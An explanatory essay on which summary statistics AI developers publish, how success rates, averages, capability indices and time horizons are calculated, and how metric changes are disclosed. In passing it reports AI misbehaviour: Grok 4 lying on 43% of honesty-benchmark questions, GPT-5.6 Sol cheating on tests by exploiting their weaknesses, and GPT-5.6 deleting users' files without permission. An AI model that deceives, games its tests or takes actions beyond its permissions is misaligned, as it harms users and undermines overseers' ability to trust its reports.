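# Which summary statistics AI developers should have to publish, and whether they must disclose a change of metric

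## What AI developers report about their models, and to whom

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, often on thousands of tasks, and keep records of how the models behave in use. Outsiders see little of this beyond a few headline numbers, such as the share of coding problems a model solves or the share of harmful requests it answers. For the most part, each developer decides which numbers to publish and when to replace one with another.

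This raises the policy questions of which summary numbers a developer should have to publish, and whether it must disclose when it changes how it calculates one or stops reporting it. Until some governments began to legislate, only promises that the companies made in 2023 and 2024 addressed these questions.

### From test run to published sentence

An *evaluation* is a structured test of what a model can do or how it tends to behave. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with fixed tasks and fixed scoring, so that testers can compare one model with another. Testers run the model through a *harness*, which is the software, tools and limits that surround it during the test. A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best models score so high that testers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

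xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) shows how a test result turns into a public statement. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, wanted to know how often its model Grok 4 lies. It used MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. For each question the testers put the model in a scenario where lying would pay and recorded its response. They then drew out the model's beliefs in a separate scenario and compared the two. A question counted as a lie if the model's beliefs were consistent and its response explicitly contradicted them. Lies divided by questions came to 0.43.

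That figure is an *aggregate statistic*, a number that summarises many results or events. An aggregate statistic becomes a *summary metric* when a developer uses it repeatedly to state how capable or safe its models are, or how fast they are improving. A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. In its framework, xAI required a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK before it would deploy a system. (The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes the criterion and dismisses it as near-meaningless.) Grok 4 passed with a rate of 0.43. In the card, xAI said that the model, with its safeguards, posed a low overall risk of malicious use and loss of control. A reader of that sentence alone would not learn that the model had lied on 43% of the questions.

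xAI set a second limit, for misuse: the model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted queries". The author of the LessWrong post complained that xAI never stated whether Grok 4 met it. The card offers more than one candidate number. Grok 4 answered at most 1% of xAI's own harmful queries, even when testers added a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat the safeguards. It answered 14% of the requests in AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious jobs for models that act through tools. So the verdict depends on which test counts.

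Most developers rely less on numbers at this step. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), in which the nonprofit evaluator METR compared the safety frameworks of twelve companies, singles out xAI and the start-up Magic for their heavy use of quantitative benchmarks. By contrast, a model meets OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat. Staff have to judge whether a set of scores amounts to that, and they can change how much weight they give each score without changing any published number. Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In its technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, available in the bilingual edition *Gemini v2.5技术报告英中对照版* (2025), Google used a single sentence to report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained significantly in some capabilities and had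 reached none of the levels.

Such sentences usually appear in a *system card*, the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards. Google and xAI call this a model card. A *risk report*, which a developer issues periodically, covers the risks from all of the developer's models, including those that only its own staff use.

A *metric change* means dropping, replacing, redefining or recalculating a summary metric, or changing its weight in a decision. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), from the same company under its new trading name, gives a small example of why such changes matter. On version 1.0 of DeepSWE, a test of software repair, Grok 4.5 scored 62.0% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored 55.8%. On version 1.1, Grok 4.5 scored 53.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 59.0%. The models were the same, but the testers had changed both the benchmark version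 and the harness, so a reader can't tell how much each change affected the scores.

The change of version creates a *break in series*, a point after which values of a metric can no longer be compared directly with earlier ones. SpaceXAI printed both sets of scores, so readers can at least see the jump. A developer with a longer run of old values would also need *restatement*, which means recalculating the earlier values under the new definition so that they can be compared with the new ones. A change is a *material change* if it could lead an informed reader to a different conclusion. This change is material because it reverses the order of the two models.

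### Four kinds of result, three audiences

People use the word "results" for four different things, and confusing them leads to mistakes in arguments about disclosure. One is *raw records*, the transcripts and logs of individual runs, such as Grok 4's responses to each MASK question. Another is a *score on one test*, such as the 0.43.

An *index* combines the results of many tests into one number. OpenAI uses its Recursive Self-Improvement Index to measure how well its models can help build their successors. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #77* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 scored 16.2 points higher on the index than GPT-5.5, but readers can't tell from that number which tasks the model got better at.

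An *operational statistic* measures what happens outside any test, such as incidents per 1,000 sessions or the share of a company's research that AI carries out. In a case from the same newsletter, several users reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files without permission, and an OpenAI employee replied that such incidents were very rare. Users had no published rate to check that claim against.

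Developers can report any of this information to the public, to a regulator in confidence, or to an auditor. The public sees only what the developer publishes. Outside researchers can rerun a public benchmark, but not an internal one like SpaceXAI's MTS Eval, which has 29 tasks drawn from its own engineers' work. A regulator who promises confidentiality can receive details that would help an attacker or a competitor, such as the exact questions in a bioweapons test.

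An auditor is an independent party who inspects the raw records behind a developer's published number and checks that the number follows from them. Outside testers run their own tests instead, as two organizations did before OpenAI released GPT-5.6. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found ways to defeat the model's cyber safeguards "within hours", and METR concluded that the model cheats more than any other public model it has assessed.

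### Reporting by promise

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made several pledges to the Biden administration. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), they would report publicly on what their systems can do, where they fall short, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate. According to the American nonprofit SSTI, the companies agreed to publish a report for every significant new public release.

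According to the wording quoted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), the reports were to include safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. Companies could withhold findings on dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. The quoted wording lists topics but no metric that a company must report. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that the commitments also did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

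The pledges also applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2 (Digital Watch, *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies*). A company could therefore argue that a new model fell outside them. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". But OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, a model it had tested and placed below its danger thresholds, as Kahn and Nolan (2025) noted in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. Without a report, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 was still below those thresholds.

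Companies made a second round of promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The UK government announced sixteen initial signatories, this time including xAI. In the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the signatories promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds for severe risk and assess whether their models had breached them. They also promised to be transparent with the public about these measures, unless publishing information would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit for society. They should still share more detailed information that they could not publish with trusted actors such as their home governments.

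In the Seoul text, the signatories also accepted that their approaches might evolve and promised to explain such changes publicly, with reasons. This is the closest either set of promises comes to covering a change of metric, but the wording is loose. It suits a change to a whole framework, such as OpenAI's published revision of April 2025, which removed persuasion from the risks the company assesses before release. Kahn and Nolan found governance experts divided over that revision, with some praising its openness and others alarmed by its content. The signatories did not specify whether a company changes its "approach" when it replaces one benchmark with another between two system cards.

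### Two late reports in 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as a "preview" in late March 2025 without a model card, though it claimed that the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". On April 2 a spokesperson told *Fortune* that the documents were forthcoming. The six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". He suggested that Google had either released the model before it finished testing or was now holding back results until a model reached all users. Google said any suggestion that it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate".

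In the April card, Google also promised further reports on dangerous-capability tests "at regular cadences", one of them "coming soon". When Google updated the card on May 9, it removed that sentence from the opening paragraph. Google still promised one technical report per model family, and it published a longer report in late June.

The dispute was about what counts as a "release". If a public preview counts, Google was about three weeks late with a document short on detail and three months late with a full one. If only the finished product counts, a preview can run for months with no report due. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) describes an open letter that August in which 60 UK lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, to publish safety evaluations on a set timetable, and to name its outside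 testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the UK institute had tested Gemini 2.5, a question it had declined to answer in April.

xAI's lapse was plainer. It released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, the date in Microsoft's *Grok 4* catalogue entry, and published no safety report at all. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, got no reply when she asked whether one existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, insisted that the company had run tests for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, called the omission "reckless".

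xAI dated its card August 20, six weeks after the launch, and the contents show what the delay cost. On text questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory work, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's interface for developers and 71% in the consumer version. xAI put human experts at 22.1%. It named biology as its area of highest concern and explained that it had added filters against bioweapons requests. A high score on such a test indicates capability and does not by itself prove greater risk, as xAI pointed out. Still, customers had been using the model for six weeks before the public could see either the score or the explanation.

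### What developers publish now

Model cards have since become routine. Google DeepMind, the Google division that builds Gemini, keeps a public list, *Model cards*, with 28 entries for the Gemini family alone, from Gemini 1.0 to Gemini 4 Argon. The list is a poor guide to whether cards were published on time, because it shows only the date of each card's latest version. The entry for Gemini 2.5 Pro is dated June 27, 2025, and does not mention the April card or the weeks when the model had no card.

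OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards with enough figures for competitors to reuse. SpaceXAI took its rivals' scores from their system cards for its comparison on CyberGym, which tests the ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI gave its self-improvement figure in the launch announcement for GPT-5.6, so readers may have to look in several places to find all of a developer's summary metrics.

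xAI's record since Grok 4 is uneven. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) came out in September 2025. In November, for xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), the company reused the refusal test from the two earlier cards, which is what a reader needs to follow a trend. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) followed in December, written to comply with a new Californian law, and the company tested for the risks in that framework in xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026).

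Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on July 8, 2026, and SpaceXAI dated the model's card July 14. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that SpaceXAI may have broken the Californian law by launching without the required report. xAI had set out to assess the model's "safety profile" in the Grok 4.20 card, whereas SpaceXAI described the primary purpose of the Grok 4.5 card as detailing the model's capabilities, though it kept sections on safety. SpaceXAI also changed its honesty test to "MASK-Rectified", so readers can't tell whether the company's models lie less than they did at the earlier score of 0.43 without knowing how far the two tests measure the same thing.

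SpaceX claimed that Grok 4.7, launched in September 2026, achieved record results at blocking malicious requests on two benchmarks (Deutscher, 2026, *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*). In the Grok 4.5 card, the company had described one of these benchmarks, HackerBench, as its own internal suite.

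## How a summary metric is calculated, and what it leaves out

### Success rates and sampling error

The simplest summary metric is a success rate, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. Grok 4's dishonesty rate of 0.43 on the 1,000 MASK questions is calculated this way, with each lie counted as a "success".

A different set of 1,000 questions of the same kind would have produced a slightly different rate. Statisticians call this sampling error, and they estimate its usual size with the standard error:

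standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the rate and n is the number of questions. For MASK, the formula gives a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. In about 95 samples out of 100, the measured rate lies within two standard errors of the rate the model would show on an endless supply of such questions, so xAI's 43% implies a range of roughly 40% to 46%. xAI's limit was 50%, so luck in the choice of questions doesn't explain why Grok 4 passed. Small tests are much less precise. If a model solved half of the 29 tasks in SpaceXAI's MTS Eval, the margin would be 18 points either way.

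The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but often they aren't. In September 2026 Anthropic ran its model Claude Mythos 5.1 on ExploitBench, a benchmark of 41 security flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Testers gave the model ten runs at each flaw, 410 in all, and it produced a complete working exploit in 222 of them, or 54%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be about 5 points. But a model that exploits a flaw once will probably exploit it again. If all ten runs at a flaw always ended the same way, the testers would effectively have only 41 observations, and the margin would be 15 points. The actual margin is somewhere between the two, and readers can't work it out from the success rate and the number of runs alone.

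### Averages over unequal tasks

Most benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, and whoever averages the scores has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose a benchmark has 90 short tasks and 10 long ones. Model A solves 81 short tasks and no long ones, while Model B solves 72 short tasks and 5 long ones. If every task counts equally, A leads by 81% to 77%, but if the short and long groups count equally, B leads by 65% to 45%. Both calculations are valid, so a developer who may choose between them after seeing the results can decide which model ranks first.

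The same problem arises with partial credit. ExploitBench divides an attack into 16 steps, from crashing the program to taking full control of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 compares that model with the older Opus 4.8. With a harness that prompted the models to continue when they stopped early, Opus 5 completed an average of 10.14 steps and Opus 4.8 completed 5.56, so the new model looks almost twice as good. Counting runs with and without those prompts, Opus 5 produced 99 complete exploits and Opus 4.8 produced 2. Anthropic published both measures, but a developer could publish only the average, which would be accurate but leave out the change that matters most to anyone defending a browser.

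One huge value can dominate an average of multiples. Suppose three trials speed up a program by 2, 4 and 60 times. The ordinary average is 22. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three values and takes the cube root, is about 8, and the middle value is 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview used the geometric mean to report that staff thought the model made them about four times as productive. Their answers varied widely, so the ordinary average would have been higher.

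An average also mixes what a model can do with how often it does it. In one Anthropic test, a model tries to speed up the training of a small language model, and Anthropic averages the results of about 30 trials per model. Opus 4.7 achieved an average speed-up of 50.67 times, and its successor, Opus 4.8, achieved 32.64 times. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.8 usually stopped after one further round of improvements, treating the result as good enough, but its best attempts came close to those of Opus 4.7. The average is the useful figure for a customer, but the best attempts may matter more to someone assessing whether a model is dangerous, because a determined user can try again.

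### Item response theory

An index has to combine tests that different models took at different times. Developers rarely run every model on every benchmark, so the table of scores has many gaps, and a plain average would reward a model for having taken the easy tests. *Item response theory* deals with this. Exam designers developed it to compare candidates who sat different papers, and it estimates the ability of each candidate and the difficulty of each question together. In AI measurement the candidates are models, and each "question" can be a whole benchmark. In a common form of the theory, the expected score is:

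expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a describes how steeply scores rise with ability on that benchmark. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

An invented example shows how the formula handles missing scores. Suppose a is 1 throughout and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model X scores 73% on it, so the formula gives X an ability of 1. X scores 27% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2. Model Y was tested only on the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so its ability is 3. This puts Y on the same scale as X, and the formula predicts that Y would score 95% on the easy benchmark. With real data, no set of values matches every score exactly, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that fit best overall.

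In this example, model X is the only link between Y and the easy benchmark. If X had done badly on the hard benchmark for some unrelated reason, such as a faulty harness, the error would have carried directly into the estimate of Y's ability. An index needs many such links to be reliable.

The formula also explains why saturated benchmarks are so little use. A rise from 98% to 99%, near the top of the curve, corresponds to a gain in ability about 18 times as large as a rise from 50% to 51%, near the middle. One badly written question can therefore greatly change the estimate for a very strong model.

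The scale has no natural zero. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Whoever builds the index has to *anchor* it by assigning a fixed value to some model, and choose the size of a point. A 10-point gain can't be converted into tasks, hours or money without more information.

### Anthropic's capability index

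Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses this method. Anthropic made its own version for Mythos Preview in April 2026. It used scores for about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, on hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. It counted the same model under different settings, such as with and without written-out reasoning, as separate models. Anthropic explained in the Opus 5 card that the anchor is Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from June 2024, with a value of 130.

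Only a few models and tests appear in both the public and the internal data. Anthropic therefore warned that its values can't be compared with Epoch's, and it named its version the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, to distinguish the two. Anyone can apply the method to public scores, but outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's numbers because the internal benchmarks are secret.

The Opus 4.7 value of 154.1 comes from a comparison that Anthropic made for Opus 4.8 using only 11 benchmarks, in which Opus 4.8 had 155.5 and Mythos Preview 158.3. In June, with a fuller set of benchmarks, Anthropic put the best version of Mythos Preview at 158.9 (interval 156.2 to 162.8) and the new Mythos 5 at 161.3 (interval 157.3 to 165.4). In July, it gave Opus 5 a value of 162.1 (interval 158.0 to 167.3), based on 40 benchmarks. This was the highest value so far, but Anthropic called it statistically indistinguishable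 from the value for Mythos 5. Because Anthropic refits the whole index for each card, values are comparable only within the same card.

Anthropic calculates the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reporting the range of the middle 95% of results. The intervals show how much a value depends on particular benchmarks, but they aren't a full margin of error. Any two refits share most of their benchmarks, so their results are close together. For a simple average, the spread across random 80% subsets is only half the standard error. Unless Anthropic corrects for this, its intervals are probably too narrow, perhaps about half as wide as they should be.

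Refitting also can't account for benchmarks that were never in the collection. Anthropic said its greatest uncertainty was the choice of benchmarks, because a different but equally reasonable choice could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. It used the capability benchmarks its staff regularly track, and acknowledged that this is also a selection. Most of these benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which widened the model's error bars.

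A single ability score also leaves out how a model's abilities vary from task to task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both score about 162 on AECI, but in the Opus 5 card, Anthropic judged Opus 5 substantially worse at exploiting software flaws. In a long biological design task, Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept getting stuck in loops of checking its own work. Opus 5 did better on a hard version of the training speed-up test, achieving a speed-up of 14.19 times, compared with 8.36 times for Mythos 5. A regulator worried about cyberattacks or biological weapons would learn little from the two models' AECI scores.

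### The slope ratio

Anthropic built the index mainly to measure how fast its models are improving, and whether the pace is rising. For that purpose it uses the *slope ratio*:

slope ratio = recent points per year / earlier points per year

Anthropic takes each model's best setting and leaves out any model that doesn't advance the frontier, meaning the best value reached so far. It plots the remaining values against time and picks a *breakpoint*, the model at which the recent period starts. It then fits one straight line to each period and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The size of a point cancels out in this ratio, so readers don't need to know what a point means. But each line is fitted to only a few models.

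The choice of breakpoint matters a great deal, as invented numbers show. Suppose that a developer's index rises by 14 points a year, or 3.5 a quarter, and then by 7 points in the latest quarter. The ratio depends on where the recent period starts:

| Recent period (invented data) | Points gained | Points per year | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter | 7 | 28 | 2.0 |
| Last two quarters | 10.5 | 21 | 1.5 |
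| Last three quarters | 14 | 18.7 | 1.3 |
| Last four quarters | 17.5 | 17.5 | 1.25 |

All four ratios describe the same events, so a developer could pick the top row to report a doubling or the bottom row to play it down.

The short period isn't simply the alarmist choice, because it picks up a real acceleration soonest. Its weakness is noise. Mythos 5's interval extends about 4 points either way. If the last value in the invented series were wrong by that much, the one-quarter ratio could be anything from 0.9 to 3.1, and the two-quarter ratio anything from 0.9 to 2.1. (The real uncertainty may be smaller, since errors in neighbouring values can partly cancel.)

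The ratio also depends on which date is assigned to each model. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely on February 24, six weeks before the company published the card. In the invented series, moving only the last value six weeks earlier would raise the one-quarter ratio from 2.0 to about 3.7.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three previous models and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. Because it published the range, readers don't have to trust a single choice of breakpoint. Anthropic also tested the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models, and described the ratio as relatively stable. But in the conclusion a few pages later, it wrote that the size of the bend varied significantly under such changes. Readers can rely on the direction of the bend more than on any of the figures.

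A two-piece line also can't show at first whether an acceleration will last or was a single jump. In the invented series, the ratio is 2.0 at the 7-point quarter in either case. If growth then returns to 3.5 points a quarter, the ratio measured from the start of the jump falls to 1.5 after one more quarter and to 1.25 after three. Only results from later models can show which of the two happened.

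Anthropic's later figures look more like a jump. In its card for Opus 4.7, the company fitted a line to its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, within the error bars, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months of progress at the old rate. When Mythos 5 followed in June, Anthropic found it a similar distance above the line. It concluded that the trend had moved up once and then continued at the old pace, and that this was inconsistent with gains that build on each other.

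The test was weaker than that wording suggests. Mythos 5 came two months after Mythos Preview. In that time, the index would have risen by 2.3 points at the old pace and 4.5 at twice that pace. It rose by 2.4, which fits the old pace, but each value is uncertain by about 4 points. METR's outside tests were also consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though they included too few tasks to put an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do. The case for a single jump was stronger by September, when Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 above the old trend line by a similar margin.

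### From the ratio to a decision

Under Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, a model can cross the threshold for automated AI research in two ways. It could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or there could be a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research. Anthropic interprets this acceleration as a doubling of the pace of progress. The slope ratio is relevant only to the second way.

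Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, although part of the model's range, 1.86 to 4.3, was above 2. A reader who knew only the ratio and the doubling rule might have expected the opposite. Anthropic based its decision on what had caused the advance. The people behind it told Anthropic staff in interviews that it came from human research, with no significant help from AI. The company also pointed out that the slope reflects the work that went into Mythos Preview, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models. It estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would yield less than a doubling of progress, because research also needs computing power. When it followed up early reports of major discoveries by the model, it found that the contributions were smaller than reported or different from what had been described.

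Anthropic said the interviews were its most direct evidence and also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details of the research were sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information, but the public got only the number that raised the question and a summary of the evidence that answered it.

In later decisions the index remained one of several pieces of evidence. For Opus 5, Anthropic cited the AECI value and partly published internal measures of research speed, but gave the most weight to its staff's experience that the model was not close to replacing senior researchers. It no longer relied on its older research tasks, because recent models beat the best human results on almost all of them. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, objected that now that those tests were saturated, Anthropic was "going on vibes", and that nobody seemed to be fixing it. The objection is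 reasonable, because outsiders can't check the staff's experience. But the slope ratio would be a poor substitute, since on its own it can't separate human from AI contributions.

The rule about which models count also leaves room for judgement. Opus 5 had the highest value Anthropic had measured, but in July Anthropic treated it as a non-frontier model, so the slope ratio did not change. That was defensible because Opus 5's lead over Mythos 5 was tiny, but in September Anthropic described it as "our previous frontier". Each line has so few models that adding or leaving out one can change the ratio.

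### Scoring rules and harnesses

Calculating a summary metric requires first deciding what counts as a success. METR's time horizon, for example, can depend heavily on that decision. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete each task in its collection, then fits a curve relating a model's success rate to task length. The time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

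GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in some test runs, for instance by exploiting a weakness in a test instead of doing the task, which made its time horizon hard to determine. In June 2026 METR published three horizons for the model: 11.3 hours if cheating runs count as failures, 71 hours if they are left out, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest. The two larger figures are also rough, because METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

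Whether to count cheating as failure depends on what the metric is for. It should count as failure for someone who wants to use the model for work, because cheated work is worthless to the customer. But people worried about what the model could do if it put the same ingenuity into the task might take more seriously the higher figures, which don't count cheating as failure.

The harness can matter just as much. On September 3, 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view during a long task. The first figure is better for comparing developers, while the second is closer to what a customer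 could get with OpenAI's tools. A reader who saw 62.7% in one report and 99.9% in the next could mistake the difference for rapid progress, although the model was the same.

A test result can also depend on the hardware used. Anthropic found that its training speed-up test had run on whichever type of processor was free, and that the results varied with the type. When the company reran the test on a single type, the figure for Opus 4.7 rose from 34.77 times to 50.67 times.

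### What an outsider needs to know

To interpret a success rate, a reader needs to know the number of separate tasks, the number of runs per task, the rule for counting a success, and the harness, including its limits on time and computing. For an average, the reader also needs to know the weights and whether the figure describes typical attempts or the best ones. For an index, the reader needs to know which benchmarks are behind each model's value, what the anchor is, and how the developer calculated the error bars. For a slope ratio, the reader also needs to know which models counted as frontier models, their dates, and the result for every breakpoint the developer tried.

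Anthropic publishes much of this for AECI, including the anchor, the number of benchmarks for most values and a range of slope ratios. The largest gap is the individual benchmark scores. For METR's review of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic provided scores on 212 benchmarks, covering that model and others, while the public value of 161.98 was calculated from 46. Without the individual scores, readers can't check whether the trend holds when the coding tests are dropped or only the unsaturated tests are kept, so they have to accept Anthropic's selection.

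## Ways a summary metric can change

Developers and testers can revisit any of these choices between reports. They can drop a benchmark, repair its questions, fit a new curve to old runs, or keep publishing a score that no longer affects any decision. Readers lose something different in each case and would need a different notice to make up for it.

| Change | What readers can no longer compare | Notice that would repair it |
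|---|---|---|
| Dropped | New models with old ones on that test | The reason, the last scores, and older models' scores on the replacement |
| Kept but no longer relied on | The reasoning behind earlier and later decisions | A statement that the score has lost its role, and what now fills it |
| Recalculated with new data | Values taken from different reports | Every model's new value, in each report |
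| Redefined | Old values with new ones, and any trend that mixes them | Old and new values side by side for as many models as possible |
| Test items corrected | Scores on the two versions | A version number, a count of the items changed, and reruns of older models |
| Withdrawn as flawed | Possibly all past scores, even with each other | The faults, how common they were, and which decisions relied on the scores |
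| Threshold reworded | Verdicts, though not scores | Both wordings, and the current model's verdict under each |

### Dropping a test, or ceasing to rely on it

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic dropped CyberGym, a test of exploiting known software flaws, because it considered the test saturated. It kept three other cyber tests and added two, CyScenarioBench and ExploitGym.

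The notice names the test and gives a reason that other developers can check against their own scores. But the series of CyberGym scores stops, so SpaceXAI, which had compared Grok 4.5 with its rivals on that test, can't extend the comparison to Opus 5 in the same way. A last CyberGym score for Opus 5 would not have helped much, since a saturated test barely separates the newest models. Readers learn more when a developer runs several older models on the new tests, because those models' scores on the old test still differ.

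A developer can also keep reporting a test that no longer informs its conclusions. Anthropic used to treat a set of automated AI research tasks as "rule-out" tests. If a model failed them, the company could be confident that the model lacked skills probably needed to speed up AI research. Passing them removes that assurance but doesn't show that the model can speed up research.

Opus 5 beat the thresholds on all but two tasks. In a compiler-writing task, it passed 80.91% of the complex tests, below the threshold of 90%. In a forecasting task, its error was 5.68, above the threshold of 5.3. Anthropic therefore reports the results only so that readers can compare models, as it states in the card.

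This is a clear notice. Without it, a reader who found the same kind of table in two cards could assume that Anthropic had reasoned from it in the same way both times. Anthropic not only stopped relying on the tasks in the table, but also left out every task with a maximum score except the compiler task, because the omitted tasks no longer separate recent models.

### Recalculating an index

Anthropic refits its capability index for every report after adding new models and results, so earlier values change a little even though the method stays the same. The value for Mythos Preview, for instance, went from 158.3 to 158.9.

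Anthropic warns that new values don't exactly match those in previous reports, and says the shifts are well within its error bars. The warning is useful, but readers must still work out which old figures they can use. If each card included a table of every model's refitted value, nobody would need to combine figures from two cards.

### Redefining a metric

METR redefined its time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, and listed the changes in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). It revised 53 tasks, added 73 and removed 15, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that would take a person at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

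It then published old and new values together. These are some of them, in minutes:

| Model | Old definition | New definition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old figure for Opus 4.5, which METR announced in December, was 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes). To separate the effects of the two changes, METR also ran the model on the old tasks with the new software and got 270 minutes. On those figures, the new software lowered the result by about 19 minutes and the new tasks raised it by about 50. The split is rough because results also vary randomly between runs and the margins of error are wide.

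The table also shows that a single conversion factor can't join the two series, because estimates fell for the oldest models and rose for the newer ones, making the trend steeper. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR described progress as 20% more rapid under the new definition. But cutting the doubling time by a fifth makes growth about a quarter faster, so even a careful notice can understate a change by a few percentage points.

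METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models for which it had old values. Developers had withdrawn some of the others, some would have needed major changes to the software around them, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. For the long trend since 2019, METR therefore combined its old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with new values for later models. The doubling time was 196 days, the same as before, but both calculations use identical values for the first three models, which makes the agreement less reassuring.

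Restatement also has a deadline, because outsiders can't test a model once its developer removes it. METR ran an early version of GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview on the new tasks before those models went out of service, but only with the old software. A developer that keeps copies of its models can still test them, so it has less excuse for not restating old values.

### Correcting a formula

Five weeks after the redefinition, METR corrected a mistake in how it calculated the metric. The curve that it fits for each model has this form:

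chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length, h is the model's time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR meant to choose the h and β that best fit the model's results, but its code also penalized large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the collection, and few tasks are long enough to show where it starts to fail. If its success curve is too flat, it falls to 50% at too long a task length, and the horizon is overestimated. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. METR first reported a horizon of roughly 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 sets new AI task time horizon record*, and the corrected figure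 is 11 hours 59 minutes.

METR publishes its current values on a web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a dated log of updates. In a one-line entry for March 3, METR disclosed a "regularization mistake that affected our measurements" but didn't give the size or direction of the effect. It published the full explanation, with a chart of the values before and after, on March 20. Until then, readers of the log couldn't tell whether the change mattered. Adding "recent models down by up to 20%" to the March 3 entry would have been enough.

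The correction mattered despite the wide error bars. The original interval for Opus 4.6 ran from six hours to nearly 98, so almost any revision would have fallen inside it. That width reflects uncertainty about which tasks METR happened to choose, whereas the mistake in the formula shifted the figures for all the strongest models in the same direction. Developers who describe a revision as "within the error bars" should therefore also give its size.

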